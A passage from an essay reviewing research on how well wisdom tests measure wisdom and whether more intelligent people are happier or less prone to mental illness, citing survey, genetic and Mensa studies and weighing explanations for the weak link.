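Psychologists have not agreed on what a wisdom test should measure. Dong and colleagues say that there have been almost as many definitions of wisdom as research teams. Some researchers rate people's answers to problems, such as what to consider when a 15-year-old girl wants to marry right away. Others ask people to rate themselves.

Self-ratings are a particularly awkward way to measure wisdom. If wise people know their limits, they may rate themselves lower than fools do. In published studies, wisdom scores correlated at 0.14 with a tendency to give answers that make one look good, and at 0.25 with self-esteem. Some questionnaires also come close to asking about wellbeing directly. One includes the statement "My peace of mind is not so easily upset as it used to be", and people who agree with it will tend to report greater wellbeing whether or not they make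 wise decisions.

This overlap can't explain the whole link with wellbeing, because Dong and colleagues found the link for rated answers as well as for self-ratings. But the link doesn't appear on every test. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes a study that asked people about their strengths and weaknesses as a friend and rated how much insight they showed into their own lives. Their scores didn't correlate with wellbeing. Someone who sees their own life clearly may notice more to regret, and so may not be more content.

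The same person can also reason wisely on one occasion and badly on another. *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016) found that how wisely a person reasoned varied widely, and that people reasoned more wisely about social situations than about other situations. On occasions when people reasoned more wisely, they also had more positive feelings and were more forgiving. But people who were wiser in general differed from others in only a few ways. In the four-week diary study, scores from before and after the training correlated at 0.48, so a single session is only a moderate guide to how wisely someone usually reasons.

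A more basic problem is that we can learn little about people's ends from these tests. In 2019, a group of wisdom researchers agreed that wise reasoning has to be morally grounded, for example in a wish to balance one's own interests with those of others. But Grossmann's raters look for compromise and attention to other people's views, and the swindler could show both. He understands how his victims think, expects circumstances to change, knows what he doesn't know, and prefers settling complaints to going to court. Compromise also isn't always wise, for instance when one side is being robbed. Swartwood argues that wisdom is an ideal, so psychologists can't discover what it is just by collecting data.

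Researchers could still test part of the fourth premise. They could record the goals of people of different ability, wait until some have achieved them, and ask those people whether the goals were worth achieving. This would identify goals that people came to regret, but not bad goals that they were happy to have achieved, such as getting rich by swindling others.

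## Happiness and satisfaction with life

Researchers have rarely asked people whether the goals they achieved were worth achieving, but they have often asked them how happy they are with their lives. If intelligence helped people choose good goals and reach them, more intelligent people should be happier. Most studies find they are only slightly happier, if at all.

### Mood, happiness and life satisfaction

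Mood is how someone feels now or has felt lately, such as calm, bored or full of energy. Overall happiness is how happy people say they are in general, and surveys often measure it with a single question. Life satisfaction is people's judgement of their life as a whole, which involves comparing the life they have with the life they want. A new parent who has been up all night may be in a terrible mood but still very satisfied with life.

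Veenhoven and Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, treat happiness and life satisfaction as the same thing. Armitage, Wootton and colleagues (2024), in *An exploration into the causal relationships between educational attainment, intelligence, and wellbeing*, measured them separately and got different results.

Researchers have to rely on self-reports of happiness, but they should measure intelligence with tests. Veenhoven and Choi note that people who think they are intelligent are much happier than others, even though tested intelligence makes little difference. Happy people tend to have higher self-esteem, so they may rate their own intelligence more generously.

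### Surveys of adults

Veenhoven and Choi reviewed 23 studies of 15,827 people in ten countries and found no overall link between intelligence and happiness. Six of the studies measured ordinary people's intelligence first and their happiness later. In four of these, high scorers were no happier than low scorers, and in one, people with better verbal ability were happier. In the sixth, a study of 422 managers at the Bell Telephone Company, those with higher ability tended to be less happy 20 years later (a correlation of −0.26), according to the World Database of Happiness' *Findings on Happiness and Intelligence*. But managers at one company are a narrow group, and 37% of the original participants had dropped out by then.

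The studies were too varied to pool, and comparing them one by one can miss a weak correlation. In a study of 100 people, a true correlation of 0.1 will reach statistical significance only about one time in six, so large surveys are more informative.

*The relationship between happiness and intelligent quotient* (Ali, Ambler and colleagues, 2012) analysed a 2007 survey of 6,870 adults in England. Participants read 50 words aloud, and the researchers estimated IQ from the number of mistakes. People with IQs of 70 to 79 were the least happy. In this group, 11.5% said they were "not too happy", compared with 7.4% of the whole sample. Among people with IQs of 120 to 129, 43.4% said they were "very happy", compared with 40.2% of the whole sample.

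These differences are small. The average IQ was 103.3 among the very happy, 102.1 among the fairly happy and 100.2 among the not too happy. If we score the three answers as 2, 1 and 0, these averages imply a correlation of only about 0.05. A link this weak would be easy to miss in the smaller studies that Veenhoven and Choi reviewed.

Income, health, symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep, and needing help with everyday tasks explained about half of the link between IQ and happiness. For example, 60% of the lowest IQ group had low incomes, compared with 15% of the highest. These may be some of the ways low ability makes life harder, but the survey measured everything at once, so it can't show which came first. Poor health, for instance, could have reduced both income and happiness.

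In American surveys the link is also tiny, and its direction is disputed. In Experimental History, Mastroianni reports a correlation of −0.06 between happiness and scores on a short vocabulary test among 30,346 people in the General Social Survey. He takes this to mean that high scorers were slightly less happy. *Relative Verbal Intelligence and Happiness* (Nikolaev and McGee, 2016) used the same survey and found that high scorers were slightly happier. After controls for age, sex and race, each extra correct answer out of ten was associated with about 3% higher odds of a happier response. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* also lists a positive correlation, 0.06, for 2,650 Americans surveyed between 1974 and 1976, but it was no longer significant after adjustment for income, health and other differences.

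The disagreement may come from how Mastroianni numbered the answers. The survey question lists them from "very happy" to "not too happy". If he numbered them 1 to 3 in that order, a higher number means less happiness, and his negative correlation would mean that high scorers were happier. Nikolaev and McGee recoded the answers so that higher numbers meant more happiness, but Mastroianni doesn't say whether he did the same.

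Either way, the higher scorer of two people would be the happier one between 48% and 52% of the time. The test is short, which could weaken the measured link, but not by much. Khan reports in *The stupid rich and poor smart do exist* that the test's scores correlate at 0.71 with general intelligence. If vocabulary is related to happiness only through intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and happiness would be 0.06/0.71, or about 0.08.

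### Why nations may differ from individuals

Veenhoven and Choi found a much stronger link when they compared countries. Across 143 nations, average IQ and average happiness correlated at 0.60. The correlation fell to 0.35 when they controlled for buying power per person, and to 0.27 when they also controlled for the rule of law and how well governments work.

Intelligence may make people happier mainly by improving the society they live in. An able population may run better hospitals, courts and businesses, which benefit everyone. For example, people can drink clean water even if they couldn't design a treatment plant. If so, happiness could differ greatly between countries while depending very little on each person's own IQ. Garett Jones makes a similar argument about income.

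This comparison relies on the same faulty national IQ figures as much of the research on countries' incomes. The faults matter a great deal here because, as Veenhoven and Choi acknowledge, the correlation comes largely from mainly African countries with low figures for both IQ and happiness. Among richer countries, the correlation was only 0.17. Good food and medical care could also raise both test scores and happiness, without either affecting the other.

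### Gifted teenagers

*Are gifted adolescents more satisfied with their lives than their non-gifted peers?* (Bergold, Wirthwein and colleagues, 2015) tested 655 students at German academic secondary schools and classed 75 as gifted because they scored in the top 2% of the population. The researchers matched gifted students with students of average ability and similar age, sex and parents' education. All the students rated statements such as "I am satisfied with my life".

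The two groups' life satisfaction differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. If one student were picked at random from each group, the student from the more satisfied group would be the more satisfied of the two less than 53% of the time. Girls were a little less satisfied than boys, but gifted girls were not especially dissatisfied. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The schools had also already selected their students for good results, so the study can't show how gifted teenagers compare with teenagers in general.

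### Using genes to look for a cause

None of these studies can show whether intelligence itself affects happiness. Armitage and colleagues approached this question in two ways. First, they used a long-running study of people born in the Avon area of England in 1991 and 1992, who took an intelligence test at age eight and answered questions about their wellbeing at 26. On average, people who scored 15 IQ points higher were about 0.08 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives, but about 0.03 standard deviations less happy. Graduates were also more satisfied with their lives than non-graduates, but no happier.

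Second, they used Mendelian randomisation, which treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. Chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child inherits, much as it determines who gets the treatment in a randomised trial. The calculation has three main steps:

1. One large study provides an estimate of how strongly each variant is related to intelligence.
2. Another provides an estimate of how strongly the same variant is related to wellbeing.
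3. The researchers divide the second figure by the first, then average the results for many variants, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

For example, suppose a genetic variant is associated with 0.02 standard deviations more intelligence and 0.001 standard deviations more wellbeing. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of intelligence on wellbeing is 0.001/0.02, or 0.05 standard deviations.

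The method depends on three assumptions. The variants must predict intelligence. They must not be related to other things, such as family wealth, that affect both intelligence and wellbeing. And they must affect wellbeing only through intelligence. A variant that also made people more cheerful in some other way would break the third assumption.

Armitage and colleagues estimated the effects of both intelligence and schooling on a measure of wellbeing that combined life satisfaction, positive feelings, depression and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative feelings). The table gives the results in standard deviations.

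| Increase of one standard deviation in | Total effect on wellbeing | Effect with the other held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | −0.004 (not statistically significant) | −0.044 |
| Schooling (3.6 years) | 0.057 | 0.103 |

Intelligence seems to have two effects that cancel out. In a related analysis, one standard deviation of intelligence raised schooling by 0.44 standard deviations. The benefit through schooling would then be 0.44 × 0.103, or about 0.045, which almost exactly offsets the other effect of −0.044.

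The negative effect applies to people with the same amount of schooling. Armitage and colleagues suggest that very able people who leave education early may suffer from being seen as underachievers. But the total effect is the relevant one for whether greater intelligence makes people happier, and it was close to zero.

These findings are uncertain for three reasons. Parents pass on a home environment as well as genes, so a genetic variant can be related to family advantages even though each child inherits it by chance. Comparing siblings would deal with this problem, but the researchers didn't have enough genetic data on families. The variants were also rather weak predictors once the analysis separated intelligence from schooling. Finally, greater wellbeing appeared to raise intelligence, so some of the influence may run the other way, although one of the checks on that result did not confirm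 it.

### Whether very intelligent people suffer more mental illness

The research reviewed in *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (Tourreix, Besançon and Gonthier, 2023) doesn't support the common belief that great intelligence harms mental health. In one large study, 584 gifted young people were less anxious on average than 4,923 others. Gifted children were also no more likely to be depressed. Yet in a survey of a French Facebook group about giftedness, which the paper also describes, 96% of the adults who replied thought gifted children were more anxious than others.

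The best-known evidence for the belief comes from Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, asked American members whether they had various conditions, including anxiety, depression and allergies. They counted both conditions diagnosed by a professional and those that members only suspected they had. Among the 3,715 members who completed the survey, every condition was much more common than in national surveys. Karpinski and colleagues concluded that a high IQ could be a risk factor for these conditions.

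But Mensa members are not typical of people with high IQs, most of whom never join. Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health*, point out that children often take IQ tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. People who feel out of place may also be keener to join a society for people like them. And only 20 to 25% of the members Mensa invited responded to the survey, and those with a condition to report may have been more likely to respond.

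An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of people have an anxiety disorder, whatever their IQ. Among people with high IQs, 3% of those with the disorder join the society, compared with 1% of those without it. Among members, 40% of those with the disorder answer a health survey, compared with 20% of those without it.

| Group | With the disorder | Without it | Share with the disorder |
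|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a high IQ | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Those who join | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| Those who answer | 120 | 180 | 40% |

The disorder looks four times as common among intelligent people as it really is.

Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by using the UK Biobank, a health study whose participants took mental tests after joining. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the national average with 236,273 people of average ability. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. No mental disorder was more common among them than in the average group, though some, such as bipolar disorder, had too few cases to compare reliably. Allergies were more common among the high scorers, so Karpinski and colleagues may have been partly right about physical conditions.

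The UK Biobank also has a selection problem, because its volunteers are healthier than the general population. This would distort the comparison if illness kept more high scorers than average scorers from volunteering. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) used scores from the Norwegian army, which tested almost every young man born in the country in the 1970s, so it didn't rely on volunteers. The researchers looked up what general practitioners and emergency doctors had diagnosed when the men were 36 to 40.

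Of the men in the lowest of nine ability groups, 30% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder, compared with 10% in the highest group, roughly the top 4%. The rate fell steadily with ability and did not rise at the top. The exception was bipolar disorder, which was only weakly linked to ability. Across all disorders, an extra 15 IQ points went with about 29% lower odds of a diagnosis. When brothers were compared, the odds were about 19% lower, so family background explains only part of the link. Some of the link may also arise because able men are less likely to see a doctor when struggling, or because mental illness in adolescence lowered some men's test scores. Even so, these results are strong evidence against the idea that very able people are especially prone to mental illness.

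*Is intelligence related to happiness?* (Dolan, 2026) describes one study in which Mensa members reported lower wellbeing than average people, but another in which gifted adults from a long-term German project were about as satisfied with their lives as adults of average intelligence.

Intelligent people aren't noticeably happier, even if they have fewer mental disorders. This may be because most people at every level of ability have no disorder, so a large difference in the risk of illness can have little effect on average happiness. Intelligence may do more to protect a minority from misery than to make everyone else happier.

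### Explanations for the weak link

One explanation is that people judge their lives by comparing themselves with others. Nikolaev and McGee measured how far each person's vocabulary score was above or below the average for people of the same age group, sex and state. They estimated that more than 40% of those with the highest scores relative to their peers would be very happy, compared with 24% of those with the lowest. They concluded that relative ability matters more than absolute ability. But average scores differed little between the groups, so relative and absolute scores correlated at about 0.95, which makes their effects very hard to separate.

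Comparison with peers also can't by itself explain a weak link between intelligence and happiness. If people enjoy being cleverer than their peers, intelligent people should be happier. Comparison would weaken the link only if intelligent people joined more intelligent peers, as they often do at demanding universities and firms. Tourreix and colleagues report that gifted pupils in special classes can come to feel less competent because their classmates are so capable.

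Able people may also be more sensitive to comparisons. In a study that Dolan describes, people who were good with numbers were very satisfied with their lives if they had high incomes, but if they had low incomes, they were less satisfied than less numerate people with low incomes. An average across all numerate people could therefore partly hide the lower satisfaction of those with low incomes.

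People may also get used to success. A promotion may bring a few happy months, after which the new salary seems normal. Some economists argue that national happiness hasn't risen much with income because of this adaptation, though others dispute the evidence. If adaptation were complete, neither money nor qualifications would have a lasting effect on happiness. The Avon results suggest that it isn't complete, at least for life satisfaction, since graduates were still more satisfied several years after leaving university.

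Inherited temperament may matter more than either, as a reader of Experimental History argued. An older meta-analysis that Dolan cites found that being emotionally stable or outgoing mattered more than being intelligent. But temperament can't fully explain why the correlation between intelligence and happiness is near zero. If temperament accounted for half of the variation in happiness and was unrelated to intelligence, intelligence could still account for the other half, so its correlation with happiness could be up to 0.71 (the square root of a half).

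Veenhoven and Choi found it more plausible that developing academic ability has drawbacks. Studying takes time away from making friends, and intellectual work can be sedentary and alienating. The later genetic results are evidence against the schooling part of this explanation, because more schooling appeared to increase wellbeing. The part about work may still be right. Jarrett notes that clever people are more likely to be bored and frustrated in jobs that don't challenge them.

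Mastroianni explains the weak link between intelligence and happiness by arguing that living happily is a poorly defined problem, and that IQ measures only skill at well-defined ones. Two studies give this some support. Grossmann found that wise reasoning predicted wellbeing better than intelligence did, and Dolan describes a study in which the ability to manage emotions predicted wellbeing directly, while academic intelligence helped only by raising people's social and economic position. But people with higher IQs do better at avoiding mental illness and staying healthy, which are also part of running one's life. The weak link with happiness can't show that Mastroianni is right, because comparison, adaptation and temperament could each contribute to it even if intelligence helped with every kind of problem.

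### Whether happiness is what people want

All these explanations assume that happiness is a fair test of how well people pursue their goals. The reader who raised the point about temperament in Experimental History also rejected this assumption. People work longer, commute further and take fewer holidays than they would if they cared only about happiness. Many researchers conclude that people don't know what will make them happy, but the reader took this behaviour as a sign that people want other things more than happiness.

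Suppose two people each rate their happiness at 7 out of 10. One is offered a demanding job she has always wanted. She could turn it down and use the time to raise her happiness to 8, but she takes it and stays at 7. The other never gets such an offer. A survey would record them as equally happy, although the first has got more of what she wanted.

This objection is a good reason not to take the weak correlation as evidence that intelligent people pursue their goals badly. Life satisfaction should be a better test than happiness, since people can judge their lives by whatever they care about. The Avon results fit the objection, because higher scorers were slightly more satisfied but not happier. But life satisfaction is also an imperfect test, because it depends on how much people hoped for as well as what they achieved.

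The objection is also limited, because nearly everyone wants to be happy to some extent. If intelligence helped people achieve all their goals, it should make them at least a little happier, unless they gave up the gain for something else. The objection also makes it too easy to claim afterwards that people wanted whatever they got. Researchers could test it by asking people early in life how much they value happiness compared with money, status, family and other goals. If it is right, intelligence should predict later happiness better among people who put happiness first.
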